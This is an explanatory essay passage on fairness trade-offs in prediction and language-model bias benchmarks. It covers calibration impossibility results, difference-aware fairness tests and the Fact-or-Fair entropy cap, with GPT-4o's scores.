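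Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They require that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal rates or the predictions are perfect. So if a base model's probabilities were calibrated for two groups with different rates, but its predictions were imperfect, its average scores would differ between the groups among people who have the property, people who lack it, or both. Unless post-training made the predictions perfect, it could remove every such gap only by making the probabilities miscalibrated for at least one group.

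The condition that matters most depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova's analysis concerns decisions that punish people with high scores, but a false positive does much less harm when officials use the score to offer help. An earlier version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), accepts that balancing the error rates will sometimes be worth the loss of calibration. It also cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, so refusing to use any score can leave people subject to less accurate human judgement.

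Tests for bias in language models often leave unclear what the answer is for. Wang, Phan and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on stated values. Prompts like "The woman worked as" belong to a third kind, which leaves open whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed were of this third kind, and a model could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 by ignoring all differences between groups. They built 16,000 questions that also test whether a model recognises differences where they matter. Existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at this, even when the difference was factual.

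If a chat model gives the same answer for every group, that is weak evidence that it has no information about how the groups' rates differ. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences are relevant. When the researchers had models identify the relevant differences before deciding, ten models did significantly better on four benchmarks.

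### Facts about groups and guesses about people

*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same model can report group statistics accurately and avoid applying them to individuals. It uses 19 American statistics, such as rates of poverty, voting and diabetes, broken down by sex or race. Factual questions ask which group has the highest or lowest rate. Individual questions describe a situation and give only a name, age, sex and race for each person. In one, a security guard considers which of four shoppers is least likely to have stolen something. The researchers want a model to answer the factual questions correctly and to choose at random on the individual ones.

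They measure randomness with an entropy score, which is 1 when a model chooses every group equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. They then prove that accuracy limits this score. If a model gives the correct answer with probability a, and there are k options, its answers are as varied as possible when it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other k − 1. The highest possible entropy score is therefore

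−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

At 90% accuracy, the cap is 0.47 with two options and 0.31 with four. At 100% accuracy it is zero, because a model that is always right always gives the same answer.

Huang and colleagues present this as an inherent trade-off between factuality and fairness, but the cap applies only when both scores come from the same answers. A model can be accurate about groups and random about individuals, because these are different questions. GPT-4o, a chat model, did almost exactly that on the questions about sex:

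| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Entropy score | Cap at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 96% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Individual questions | 54% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o achieved 96% accuracy on one set of questions and an entropy score of 0.97 on another. Achieving both on the same questions would be impossible, but since GPT-4o achieved them on separate questions, the proof gives developers no reason to make a model less accurate about rates to make it fairer to people.

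Choosing at random is still a crude standard for individual questions. Suppose exactly one of two people has some property, and the first comes from a group with a rate of 30% and the second from a group with a rate of 20%. The chance that it is the first person is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Always naming the first person gives the most correct answers but names the wrong person 37% of the time. Choosing at random hides a real but modest difference. A model can state the 63% without misleading anyone, but a test that forces a choice turns a small difference in rates into a definite answer.

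The models were also easy to push towards such verdicts. When the prompt first stated which race had the highest rate, the six chat models chose a person of that race 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-4o, the best of the six on the factual questions about race, named the correct group only 55% of the time, so these models often lacked the right rate for race.
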